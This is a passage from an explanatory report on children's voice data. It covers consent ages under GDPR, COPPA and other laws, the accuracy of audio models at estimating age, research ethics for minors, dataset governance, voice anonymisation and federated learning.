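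Even deleting the files requires knowing where they are. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* that they sent children's recordings from two collections to a model through an outside platform, without realising that the platform kept uploaded files by default. They found the copies by inspecting the platform and had deleted them all by 18 September 2026. The platform confirmed that it had also removed them from its backups. The distributor of one collection then asked the researchers to delete their own copies of it, which they did. The researchers were careful and reported their mistake, but a parent who wanted to withdraw a child's recording that summer would have had no way of knowing that the platform had a copy.

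### Who may agree at each age

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, minors in the EU can consent alone to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, though a country can lower that age to as little as 13 (GDPR.eu, *Conditions applicable to child’s consent in relation to information society services*). For anyone younger, a person with parental responsibility has to give or authorise the consent. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, uses 13. In the US, COPPA requires a parent's permission for children under 13 but not for older minors.

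| Place | Who agrees for a 12-year-old | Who agrees for a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Parent | Parent |
| United Kingdom | Parent | The pupil |
| United States, under COPPA | Parent | Nobody, because the rule no longer applies |
| New York | Parent | The pupil, for uses that aren't strictly necessary |

Tapping the same consent box therefore has a different legal effect in each place. A fixed age is easy to apply, and a company would struggle to interview every user, but a pupil's abilities do not change on their thirteenth or sixteenth birthday.

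Article 8 applies only if a company chooses to rely on consent, according to *What are the rules about an ISS and consent* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The GDPR also lets companies use data for other reasons, for example because they need it to provide what a customer asked for. The homework app needs the recording to answer a question, but its maker would have trouble arguing that it also needs a mood label.

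In the United States, a company that must get a parent's permission to collect a 12-year-old's data may need no one's permission once the child turns 13. New York narrowed this gap with its Child Data Protection Act, which took effect in June 2025. The act covers online services that target minors or whose operators know that a user is a minor. For users aged 13 to 17, a company may process personal data only if this is strictly necessary for certain purposes or the teenager gives informed consent. The request for consent must make clear that the processing isn't necessary, and refusal must be the most prominent option. A homework app would almost certainly need this consent to label a teenager's mood. The act doesn't require a parent's agreement, even for a 13-year-old.

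In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on most social media. Parents could open restricted accounts for children aged 13 and 14. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the proposal would not change Article 8 of the GDPR. A 15-year-old in Germany could therefore open an account, but a parent would still have to consent to the use of the child's data.

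A parental consent rule also requires a way to identify the parent. Loades and colleagues note that it is nearly impossible to know who filled in an anonymous online form. Companies covered by COPPA can now compare a parent's webcam image with an identity document if they delete both immediately. A parent may therefore have to submit an image of their own face to control a child's voice data.

The KIDS Act would require digital proof of custody for the restricted accounts. Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* that no such proof exists yet, and that the EU's data protection supervisor wants the requirement postponed until it does. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* that Germany is among the countries with doubts about it.

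### Analysing a voice to find out whose consent is needed

A company has to know a speaker's age before it knows whether to ask the speaker or a parent for consent. If it estimates the age from the voice, it has analysed the voice before anyone has consented.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed this problem in February 2026. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) explains that the agency's leaders saw a tension between checking ages and COPPA's ban on collecting a child's data without permission. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, the agency won't act against a company that collects data without a parent's permission solely to determine a user's age. The company must delete the data promptly, tell parents and children about the check, keep the data secure and take reasonable steps to ensure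 the method is reasonably accurate. The policy doesn't cover services aimed primarily at children, which must treat every user as a child anyway.

This resolves the circularity only for COPPA, and only until the agency changes its policy. It also gives general services a reason not to check users' ages. A service that identifies a user as 11 knows that it has a child's data and must follow the full rule, but it may avoid that knowledge if it never checks.

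Estimating age from a voice may not be accurate enough to meet the policy's conditions either. In a study published in November 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested whether audio language models could tell that a speaker was under 13, using recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and another 250 aged roughly 8 to 11. They asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times. The models wrongly placed children above 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of their answers. The table shows the results for the 250 children.

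| Model | Wrongly "over 13", 30-second clips | Wrongly "over 13", 6-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 5.0% | 29.7% |

The figures leave out refusals and errors, which matters most for GPT-4o on the short clips. If a company treats speakers as children when the model gives no answer, the 42.5 per cent falls to 14.7 per cent. If it lets them through as older users, the figure rises to 80.1 per cent.

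An age check with a low error rate can also be weak, because children can try again. On recordings of the 28 younger children with various kinds of background noise, Gemini was wrong in 6.1 per cent of its answers. But over 27 attempts per child, it classified 19 of the 28 as above 13 at least once.

Some failures gave no sign that anything was wrong. A bug in a software library garbled the recordings on their way to Gemini, which estimated one 7-year-old's age as 48. After the bug was fixed, Gemini estimated 7 from the same recording. In 3.2 per cent of paired answers, a model classified the same speaker as over 18 but not over 13. The error fell below 3 per cent in ten of twelve tests when speakers were accepted as 13 or older only if both the yes-or-no answer and the estimated age supported it, though children could still get through by retrying.

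The sound of the voice helped the models judge age. When the researchers gave the models only transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o judged the children to be over 13 in more than half of their answers. A company that discards the sound to protect privacy therefore makes its age check less accurate.

Every child in the study was under 13, so a model that always answered "no" would have had a perfect score. The study also can't show whether software can distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is what a company in Germany would need. It seems doubtful that it can, since Gemini's estimates for the youngest group were off by an average of 1.5 years, and guessing 7 for every child would have been off by only 1.1. Stewart and colleagues didn't test software built to estimate age, which may do better, and all of the models they did test now have successors.

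Other ways of finding out someone's age also have drawbacks. Pearl Cohen's *Developments in Regulation of Children's Online Privacy* (2026) reports that UK regulators don't accept a ticked box alone as an effective check. Platforms can infer age from a user's activity, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) finds no clear data on how well this works and warns that it encourages companies to collect more. Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that age checks undermine every user's privacy. The European Data Protection Board takes a middle position in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), advising platforms to avoid checks that identify users and not to rely only on the Digital Services Act's child-safety duty to justify storing a user's age permanently.

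A simpler option for the homework app is to leave emotion inference off by default and check the age only of users who ask to turn it on. Adults would lose the feature until they proved their age, but losing a mood label on homework seems minor.

### When a parent agrees and the teenager objects

Suppose the pupil is 15 and lives in Germany. Their mother has noticed several bad weeks and turns on mood reports in the homework app, but the pupil objects. Article 8 of the GDPR requires the mother's consent but not the pupil's agreement.

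The mother has a good case because she is responsible for the pupil's safety and will have to deal with whatever is wrong, and the pupil's wish to be left alone may itself be part of the problem. Parents routinely make decisions that teenagers dislike. The evidence on maturity also gives her some support, since self-control matures several years later than reasoning.

But the reports are about the pupil, who will bear the consequences of any mistakes in them. An unwilling pupil can also easily make the reports almost meaningless by speaking in a flat voice or typing, and may then trust the mother less and stop confiding in her.

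Hein and colleagues recommend that medical research on minors aged 12 and over require consent from both the minor and the parents, so that either can block it. This gives the minor more power than assent does, which is a minor's agreement sought alongside a parent's formal permission. Their proposal concerns research, but mood reports are also optional, and the case for a teenager's veto is strong when nothing urgent depends on the reports. A mother who fears for her child's life has better options than an app, such as asking the child directly or going to a doctor.

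Teenagers can't veto a decision they don't know about. Pearl Cohen describes a draft Australian code that would require companies to tell children when a parent has consented to data collection on their behalf. This notice would let teenagers object, but it wouldn't give them the right to override the parent's consent.

### When a teenager wants help without a parent knowing

A 15-year-old who wants to talk to a counselling app about a parent's drinking probably won't do so if that parent has to give permission first. The UK's *Child’s consent in relation to information society services* (2018) avoids this problem by excluding preventive and counselling services from the rule on parental consent. The ESPAIR trial doesn't ask for parents' consent either, because requiring it would exclude the most vulnerable adolescents, including some whose parents don't know that they attend groups for sexual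 and gender diversity.

Loades and colleagues cite American figures consistent with this. Among young people who had a depressive episode in the past year, 37 per cent had received any mental health treatment in states where they couldn't consent to it themselves, compared with 46 per cent in states that allowed them to consent with few or no restrictions. The law may not explain the whole gap, because the states may also differ in other ways, such as how many therapists they have.

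There are still good reasons to involve parents. They know the teenager's history, can lock away medicines, and will be in the house at night when the app's staff are asleep. Some of the teenagers Loades and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep the option of talking to a parent. Parents were more willing to let teenagers decide alone if a health service or university ran the study. All 15 teenagers needed a parent's consent to be interviewed, so the study probably missed those with the most to hide from their parents.

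An exemption for counselling could also tempt companies to describe an ordinary chatbot as support. *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, a study of 14- to 17-year-olds who use a Californian mental health app, used an intermediate approach. Participants had to pass a three-question test of their capacity to consent and give a parent's phone number, to be used if their answers indicated risk. A teenager who is afraid of a parent might not sign up under those conditions, but would at least know the terms beforehand.

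The reasons for letting teenagers seek counselling without a parent's consent don't automatically extend to emotion inference. Teenagers choose what to tell a counsellor in words, but software that infers emotion from their tone may reveal more, both to the counsellor and to a company. A counselling app that wants to be exempt from parental consent should work without voice analysis and ask the teenager for separate consent to it.

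### A brother in the background

The 15-year-old pupil's message also recorded a nine-year-old brother arguing with someone about a game. He didn't agree to anything, the pupil can't consent for him, and their mother's agreement to the homework app probably didn't mention him.

A strict rule that the company may not keep or analyse any recording that includes him would make voice messages almost impossible in a family home, and nobody expects a person to collect signatures before leaving a voicemail. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so the pupil has broken no privacy law by sending the message.

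The company can't rely on that exception. It also can't claim that the pupil's consent covers everyone in the room, because one person's choice to share data can expose others. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) points out that sharing data with an app also affects the privacy of the user's social circle. In that study, an AI system drew inferences about users from their phone data, and 8.5 per cent of those inferences concerned medical conditions.

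A workable compromise is for the app to answer the pupil, then delete the recording without inferring anything about the brother whose voice it also picked up. Analysing his voice would require a parent's permission. If the voice belonged to a visiting friend, the permission would have to come from the friend's own parent, whom the company has no way to reach. Software might remove background voices, but it would first have to detect that a child is speaking. Age checks raise the same problem on a larger scale, and a company that detects the child may also take on legal duties it would otherwise have avoided.

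### Limits that consent cannot waive

Consent can't justify everything a company might do with a child's voice if families can't foresee later inferences, pupils can't easily refuse, and a recording's influence can't easily be removed from a trained model. This is the main argument for limits that apply regardless of consent, such as the EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada similarly writes that children and families should not be left to protect privacy on their own. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, bars companies from selling data about users they know or should know are under 18, even with a parent's consent. Dreyer explains that under the EU KIDS Act, parents could shorten but not extend the daily hour that 13- and 14-year-olds may spend on a restricted account.

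Fixed limits also help because an individual parent can't negotiate with a toy maker about what it stores, and can only accept the terms or disappoint a child. If the law forbids the worst terms, the parent will be offered better ones.

The objection to such limits is that they override a family's choice, and families know things about their children that lawmakers don't. The parents of a 10-year-old who barely speaks may want software that guesses whether a sound means delight or frustration, even if it is wrong half the time. They may have thought about the privacy risk for months and decided that it matters more for their child to be understood. A ban that covered the home would take that decision from them to protect other people's children.

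The EU's data protection supervisor has raised related objections to the KIDS Act. The criticisms Meineck lists include that the act regulates parental control too strictly and assumes traditional families. The supervisor supports EU-wide protection for young people, but warns that protecting them doesn't necessarily mean excluding them, and prefers safer design for everyone.

The objection is stronger against a law that forbids the company to infer emotions at all, because the parents of the 10-year-old would lose the product. They would lose nothing they want if the law only forbade the company to sell the labels, use them for advertising or keep them for ten years.

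## How researchers ask for consent and govern the recordings

Before university researchers approach anyone, an ethics committee reviews their plan, and it can reject a study even if every parent would have agreed to it. For example, a university might want to know whether nervous pupils learn more slowly. The committee would review its plan to record 200 pupils aged 15 as they order an imaginary lunch in Spanish, and to have software score each recording for nervousness.

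### What the committee decides

The US rules on research with minors are in Subpart D of 45 CFR 46, a federal regulation. They cover research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. A company that pays for its own study may not have to follow them, although the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of medical devices.

The committee has to judge whether the study involves minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort it may cause is no greater than what people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Ordering lunch in Spanish clearly qualifies. The nervousness score is harder to judge because the harm depends on who sees it. The main danger is a leak if the researchers keep the scores to themselves, but if the Spanish teacher sees them, a pupil could become known as anxious because of a software error. HHS guidance lets the committee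 consider protective measures, so the researchers can lower the risk by keeping the scores from the school.

| Risk to the minor | Further conditions | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | One can be enough |
| More than minimal, but the minor may benefit directly | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the minor has | Normally both |
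| Any other | The committee can't approve the study itself, but can refer it to the head of the department if it addresses a serious problem for children | Normally both |

The rules let researchers expose teenagers with depression to slightly more risk than healthy ones, since the results may help others with the same illness. Being 15 doesn't count as a disorder, so the committee probably couldn't approve the Spanish study if it rated the risk as more than minimal.

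Parental permission isn't enough, because the child must usually assent too. The rules define assent as active agreement, so a pupil who merely goes along with a recording hasn't given it. If teenagers can understand as well as adults, HHS advises giving them much the same information. A minor's refusal generally overrides a parent's permission. A 15-year-old in the US can therefore refuse to take part in a fairly harmless university study, while a 15-year-old in Germany can't legally stop a parent from turning on mood reports in a homework app. The committee can drop the requirement for assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the study offers an important benefit that they can't get elsewhere.

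The committee can also waive parental permission for a minimal-risk study that researchers couldn't practicably carry out otherwise, provided that the waiver doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare. It can do the same when asking parents isn't a reasonable way to protect the participants, as with neglected or abused children, but it must then substitute another safeguard, such as an independent advocate.

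Dutch law on medical research requires consent from both the parents and the minor at ages 12 to 15, and from the minor alone from 16. For low-risk research, Dutch ethical guidelines allow passive consent, in which researchers inform the parents and include the pupil unless a parent objects. Ribeiro, Simons and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in two Dutch schools for *Physical Activity Determinants Among Adolescents With Mild Intellectual Disability*. The US rules define permission as a parent's agreement, so an American committee would probably have to grant a waiver before researchers could treat a parent's silence as permission.

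Passive consent has the advantage of including pupils whose parents never answer letters from school. But a parent who didn't open the letter hasn't decided anything. About 90 pupils took part in the Dutch study and one caregiver opted out, which doesn't show how many of the other caregivers had read about it.

### Sixty children with Tourette syndrome

*MindTS-MMD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of emotional responses from 60 Chinese children aged 6 to 12 with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes sudden repeated movements and sounds called tics. The researchers filmed the children as they retold stories, played roles and answered questions. The tasks were meant to make them anxious, calm, focused, irritable, relaxed, shy or tense.

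A hospital ethics committee approved the study, guardians consented in writing, and every child gave assent. The day before filming, each child spent about 50 minutes getting to know the tasks, including an unrecorded practice round. A seven-year-old can't weigh the risks of data sharing but can learn from practice what the tasks feel like, which is the kind of understanding HHS suggests aiming for with younger children. A clinical psychologist attended the two-hour main session, and the researchers suspended it if a child was uncomfortable.

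The consent procedure separated two uses. The researchers could label and measure the raw recordings internally, but could share only measurements, labels and text with outsiders. All the guardians agreed to both. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't state whether a child could have taken part if a guardian had refused the sharing, so guardians may have been told about both uses without being able to refuse only the sharing.

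The release contains 10,034 records, or about 167 per child. A complete record has 18 measurements of the sound, such as pitch, pauses and jitter, and 25 of the face and body, such as blinking and head movement. It also has a transcript with names, places and schools masked, an emotion label, the child's own rating of how they felt, and a note of any tic and where on the body it occurred. The release excludes raw audio and video, and outside researchers can't get them even under an agreement.

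Nobody can play back a child's voice from the 18 acoustic measurements in the release, but the release does less to hide the child's feelings. A language model given only the transcripts picked the right emotion out of seven 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a simple network given those measurements. The test included only six children, and the topics may explain some of the gap, since a child who has just heard a frightening story will probably mention it.

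The greatest danger comes from people who know a child. Everyone in the collection has Tourette syndrome, so anyone who recognises a child learns the diagnosis. A teacher might know that a pupil blinks hard and jerks one shoulder. An aunt might recognise a family quarrel even with the names masked. In one published transcript, a child says they sometimes feel angry and want to close their book when it gets noisy. That remark is harmless, but each child has about 166 other records, all filed under the same random identifier. Anyone who recognises one record can therefore identify the rest, including the child's own account of how they felt.

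Removing the identifiers would break this link, but researchers need identifiers to test software on children it wasn't trained on. The hospital could instead sort the children into fixed training and test groups and label each record only with its group. Outside researchers would then be unable to check whether software fails for particular children.

Someone with another recording of the same child could also compute the 18 acoustic measurements from it and look for a match. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested data quality and emotion recognition but report no attempt to re-identify anyone, so it's unclear how well this would work. They withheld each child's medication and tic severity to make indirect identification harder. As a result, nobody outside the team can check whether software works worse for children with severe tics.

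To get access, researchers give their name, institution and position and sign an agreement not to re-identify children, link them to other collections or pass the data on. The hospital can refuse an applicant, but it can't easily see what an approved one does with the downloaded data. The article gives no deletion date for the raw recordings and no procedure for a family that withdraws after others have downloaded the data. It also doesn't mention asking the participants again when they become adults, which will be in 2036 for a child who was 6 in 2024.

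### Who can stand in for a parent

Three recent studies of adolescents handled consent quite differently. All three dealt with problems that a study of emotion inference would have, though none inferred emotions from voices.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not record the Dutch pupils, because school representatives feared that a recorder would discourage pupils from taking part and speaking freely. Instead, the pupils filled in postcards and made collages about exercise. They seldom mentioned money problems, and did so only where they could answer anonymously, which suggests that the schools' concern was justified. Without recordings, the researchers lost most of the pupils' exact words. A study of tone needs recordings, so its researchers can expect some pupils to hold back.

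The Dutch pupils, who were 12 to 17 and had mild intellectual disabilities, gave spoken consent, witnessed by their teachers, after an explanation in plain language with pictures. A teacher can notice when a pupil hasn't understood, but a pupil may find it hard to refuse in front of a teacher.

For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) recorded interviews with 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves, many of whom hadn't told their parents. The ethics committee waived parental consent, partly because requiring it would have limited the study to teenagers who might already have access to care. Each adolescent instead had to name a trusted adult whom the team could contact at any sign of suicide risk. The consent form set out when this would happen, and the interviewer went through it again at the start of the interview.

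Ramirez and colleagues don't state the legal ground for the waiver, but the trusted adult looks like the substitute safeguard that US rules require when parental permission wouldn't protect a minor. One weakness of the plan is that they describe contacting the trusted adult in one place and, in another, contacting the guardian if a participant had suicidal thoughts, a plan and the intent to act. A teenager who named an aunt might not expect a call to a parent. The team never had to contact anyone.

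P.C, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and determinants of anxiety, depression, and suicidal ideation among adolescents*, gave questionnaires to 304 students in Nepal with an average age of about 17. For those under 18, a principal or designated teacher consented in place of their parents, because the researchers considered direct parental consent "not feasible". They don't explain why, but nearly a third of the students' fathers worked abroad. The students gave assent.

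The researchers counselled students who screened positive and referred them for help, with the knowledge of school authorities. About 111 students screened positive for anxiety and 23 for suicide risk, so the school may have learned something private about more than a third of the participants. Where services are scarce, the school may be the best route to help. But the researchers had told students that the study involved no foreseeable harm, and a student who didn't want the principal to know might consider it harmful for the school to find out.

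If the university can't reach parents for the Spanish study, it should ask each pupil to name an adult from outside the school whom they trust to be on their side. A principal has to think about the school's reputation and discipline as well as the pupil's interests, and a school that consents to emotion inference may want the results.

### Asking about each use separately

In tiered consent, a family can agree to some uses of a recording and refuse others. This choice matters because researchers can undo some uses much more easily than others.

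| What the family agrees to | Who receives what | What researchers can do after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The study only | The research team has the recording | Delete the recording and everything made from it, though not published averages |
| Sharing measurements | Approved outsiders have tables of numbers | Remove the records from future downloads and ask recipients to delete their copies |
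| Sharing the recording | A few approved outsiders can hear the voice | Close access, which works best if outsiders can analyse the file only on the university's computers |
| Training a model that others can use | Anyone with the model has something the recording helped to shape | Leave the recording out of future training |

Tiers make a form longer and may leave researchers with a different set of participants for each use. The US rules offer a simpler alternative called broad consent, which covers storing identifiable data and using it in unspecified future studies. The form must warn people that they may never hear about those studies and might have refused some of them. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics committee can't later waive consent for the same use, though it may be able to for someone who was never asked.

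Researchers can also avoid asking for consent again by removing identifiers. The ordinary consent form must then either disclose that the data may go to other studies without further consent or promise that this won't happen. Whether researchers can do this with voice recordings depends on what counts as removing identifiers, since the voice itself can be one.

Bridge2AI-Voice, a US programme that collects voices for health research, restricts raw audio more tightly than measurements taken from it. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI-Voice Pediatric Dataset* gives approved users measurements from 41,831 recordings of 656 participants aged 2 to 17. Anyone who wants the raw audio must apply to an access committee and get their institution to sign off, and the measurements may be used only for non-commercial research, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is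 via Synapse* (2026). PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement* forbids users to publish participants' personal data or anything likely to stigmatise participants.

UMBC's *Bridge2AI Voice* describes a release without transcripts of free speech, whereas the Chinese hospital's MindTS-MMD includes masked transcripts of what children said. But the Bridge2AI-Voice programme lets some outsiders hear the children, and the hospital lets none. A family might prefer the hospital's arrangement if it worries about a recognisable voice, or the American one if it worries about a recognisable story.

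### Recording a whole day

Some researchers who study how children learn to talk have a child wear a small recorder from breakfast to bedtime. Fourteen hours of sound can make 8,400 six-second clips, and software could try to label the emotion in every clip that contains speech, which would create a record of the family's moods throughout the day.

The closest recent discussion concerns software that records whole medical appointments and writes the notes. Salvi Cruz, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) report in *Translating AI research into reality* that speakers at a 2025 symposium worried about how specific consent to continuous recording can be, who might reuse the audio and whether listeners could identify the people in it. The symposium speakers considered removing identifiers necessary but insufficient.

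These worries are greater when researchers record families at home. A mother who signs a consent form doesn't know that she will argue with her sister that evening, and the sister hasn't signed anything. Researchers can give the family a switch to pause the recorder and a few days to ask for deletions before anyone on the research team listens. Few families will play back 14 hours of audio, so they should be able to ask for a deletion by time, such as everything between six and seven, without giving a reason. If the researchers only want to know how much a child talks, they could count the words and delete the audio, and the consent should cover only that.

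### Turning 18, deleting and withdrawing

Parental permission stops being sufficient when a participant becomes an adult. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains that a parent's permission and a child's assent together aren't equivalent to an adult's own consent. Researchers must ask for that consent if they still see the participant, or if they only continue to analyse data in which they can readily identify the person. *Research Involving Children*, from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the same advice. An ethics committee can waive the requirement in both cases.

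To ask the pupils for consent again, the university would need to keep their contact details for three years. Those details link names to voices, so it could store them separately under another person's control. Suppose it reaches 120 of its 200 pupils at 18, and 100 of them agree. If it deletes the recordings of the 20 who refuse and the 80 it can't find, it loses half its data, and the remaining half may not be typical. If it keeps the recordings of those 80, it uses the voices of adults who never agreed as adults. The first consent form should tell pupils what happens if they don't reply. Deletion seems the better default for an identifiable voice with a nervousness score attached.

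The US rules set no deadline for deleting recordings, and broad consent may allow researchers to keep them indefinitely if the consent form discloses this. Keeping data for some time is reasonable because others may want to check the results, but this reason gets weaker every year while the risk from newer software grows. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted their recordings of adults once they had transcripts. Researchers who study tone need the audio for longer, but they can still set a date for deleting it.

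When someone withdraws after their data has been shared, removing it depends on knowing which records are theirs and who has copies. The identifiers that make a child in MindTS-MMD easier to expose would also let the hospital find and remove that child's records. Controlled access helps because the hospital has a list of recipients and can ask them to delete their copies. A recipient may ignore the request, so an institution can promise to request deletion but can't guarantee it.

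### When a start-up holds the recordings

Recordings made for research often end up in products. For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of 11 young companies and spin-offs that look for signs of illness in people's voices. Seven of the companies had developed commercial products from their research data, and three more were doing so. Most of the companies' work appears to concern adults, though one also studied children's developmental conditions.

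Nine of the companies obtained ethics review, three of them from commercial committees, and two sought none of their own. One of those two collected voice recordings as a mandatory part of workplace health screening, so employees could hardly refuse. Its representative described a one-page form that people agree to, but Yuhan and colleagues list the company as having no consent format. Another company let the drug firms running clinical trials handle consent, without approving the wording, so participants may not have learned much about what the voice company does.

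Other companies did much better, which shows that good consent is commercially possible. One had participants tick a separate box for each use. A French company asked for written consent even though its representative believed the law allowed it to treat starting the study as agreement.

The companies also chose where to record. One reported about 50,000 participants in India and 10,000 in four African countries, but fewer than 1,000 in Europe. A representative of another said participants in India received a few dollars a day and Americans received a lot more. In a study of minors, even a small payment can pressure a poor family to enrol a child, and the finished product may never be sold where that family lives.

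One company that had stopped operating after failing to raise money still held voice recordings from psychiatric research. No interviewee described a plan for recordings if a company closed. The people recorded had agreed to trust a particular company, and a buyer might want to use the recordings differently.

Responses from eleven companies don't establish how common these practices are. Yuhan and colleagues approached 27 companies, mostly through the Bridge2AI-Voice network, to which some of the researchers belong, and the companies described their own practices. Companies with weaker procedures were probably less willing to talk, so procedures across the field may be weaker than those reported.

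Commercial use of the recordings can be legitimate, because a screening tool can't help teenagers unless someone builds and maintains it. But a family who agreed to help a university may never have agreed to help a company. Yuhan and colleagues recommend written opt-in consent that explains how a voice can identify someone, independent ethics review that also covers private companies, and a plan, made in advance, for what happens to the recordings if a company fails.

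### A consent form for a 15-year-old

The US rules require a consent form to open with the key facts. The university could fit nearly all the important information about the Spanish study on one page.

| What the form tells the pupil | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| "Software will guess how nervous you sound. It is often wrong and can't tell what you really feel." | People believe false labels, as the teacher did with the pupil marked "hostile" |
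| "Your voice can show who you are, even without your name." | Software can pick out one pupil among hundreds from a short recording |
| "You can say no. Your teacher won't find out, and your marks won't change." | Pupils depend on their school, and a teacher who witnesses consent may make refusal harder |
| "Your teachers and parents won't see your score." | An emotion label can cause trouble at school or at home |
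| "If we think you are in danger, a trained person will talk to you first if there is time. We will then call the adult you name here." | Teenagers answer less honestly if they fear whom adults will tell, and the self-injury study left it unclear whom the team would call |
| "Tick each use you agree to: this study, sharing measurements, sharing your recording, training software." | One signature can cover uses that a pupil would have refused |
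| "We will ask you again before any company uses your recording. If our project closes, we will delete it." | Start-ups turn research data into products and may have no plan for closing |
| "We will delete your recording by 30 June 2030." | Later software can extract more from an old recording |
| "You can leave at any time. We will delete what we hold and ask others to do the same, but we can't remove your voice from software that has already learned from it." | Researchers can't recall every copy or undo training |
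| "We will contact you when you turn 18. If you don't reply within six months, we will delete your recording." | A parent's permission doesn't replace an adult's consent |
| "Please record in a quiet room and don't mention other people's names. We will cut out anyone else we hear." | Brothers, sisters and visitors haven't agreed to anything |

*Protecting Privacy With Children's Voice Data* (Holmes, 2025) suggests telling participants not to share personal information and removing the voices of people who haven't consented.

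Parents need their own form, because without one the researchers may not be able to keep their promise to withhold the score from them. *Should Parents Be Allowed to View Their Child's Survey Responses*, by WCG, an American company that reviews research ethics, advises that parents who give permission for a study can generally see what their adolescent enters in it. The form should ask parents to agree not to see the score. If they refuse, the researchers should tell the pupil before the pupil decides whether to take part.

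## Data minimisation and voice anonymisation

A company that promises to protect a teenager's voice could mean that it hides who is speaking, hides how the speaker feels, or doesn't collect the speech at all. People often confuse these aims, but a technique that achieves one can do nothing for the others. For example, if a homework app replaces the voice in a 15-year-old's message with a stranger's but keeps the tone, someone who finds the file may not recognise the pupil but can still hear that the speaker is irritated. If the app flattens the tone but keeps the voice, a classmate will still recognise the pupil.

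Data minimisation means collecting, sharing and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose, so the right technique depends on the purpose. Developers who want to know whether a homework app's explanations are too long could add a button marked "shorter, please" and record no audio, while a researcher studying tone of voice needs some of the sound.

### Recordings, features and scores

From the pupil's 30-second message, the app could keep all 480,000 numbers, a few dozen acoustic features or only the final score.

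| What the app keeps | Who is speaking | How the speaker feels | What later software could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording | Recognisable by ear | Audible | Look for anything the sound contains |
| A few dozen features | Sometimes recognisable by matching them to another recording | Partly recoverable | Look for new patterns in those features only |
| "Angry, 61 per cent" | Known through the account | Written down | Very little, and it can't check the label |

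Keeping less data protects the pupil against analysis by future software, but the smallest item in the table is also the most explicit record of the pupil's inferred emotion.

Reducing a recording to fewer numbers doesn't guarantee anonymity, because those numbers may still identify the speaker. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) uses speaker recognition software that reduces a recording to 192 numbers. The pupil's message contains 2,500 times as many, but developers train this kind of software so that the 192 numbers identify the speaker. Even ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, can tell up to 1,024 people apart, which is more than a school of 1,000 pupils, so a profile built from a few guessed attributes can also single someone out.

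Voice features meant to capture emotion can also identify the speaker. In *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise speakers from emotion vectors alone, with partial success.

Learned features may not be smaller than the recording. A single layer of wav2vec 2.0 produces about 50 feature vectors a second, which amounts to about 1.15 million numbers for 30 seconds of speech.

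A series of emotion labels can identify a person, although a single label almost never does. If a pupil is given one of four labels each day, there are about a trillion possible sequences over twenty school days. A teacher who remembers which three days a pupil was upset might be able to find that pupil in a log without names.

### Keeping the speech on the phone

With on-device processing, the phone downloads the emotion model and runs it locally. The phone infers an emotion label from the audio, uses the label to choose a response, and deletes the audio. The company never receives the recording, so its staff can't listen to it or analyse it later with a newer model, and a hacker can't steal it from the company's server.

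On-device processing limits who gets the sound, but the phone can still send the emotion label, so a teacher's dashboard could show "angry" just as before. The company could also change what the phone sends with the next update. An independent tester watching the phone's traffic would probably notice an uploaded recording, which takes tens of kilobytes even when compressed. A set of 88 features takes a few hundred bytes and would be easy to miss among ordinary messages.

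Phones also limit the size of the model. Tsaprazlis and colleagues ran their voice-changing software on a data-centre graphics card, where it used about 6 gigabytes of memory, more than a pupil's phone could easily provide. If the app uploads the message and changes the voice on a server, the company still receives the original recording. Researchers are working on lighter software, and *LiveAnon* (2026) describes a method for altering a voice while the person is speaking.

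### Training a shared model without collecting recordings

A company can use federated learning to improve its emotion model with its customers' speech without collecting the recordings. A central server sends the current model to some of the customers' phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's clips and sends back the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to phones with more clips, and repeats the process many times.

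Suppose three phones hold 10, 20 and 70 clips, and after training they return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 for one weight. The new shared value is (10 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.40 + 70 × 0.60) ÷ 100, or 0.55. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, and the server averages each one this way.

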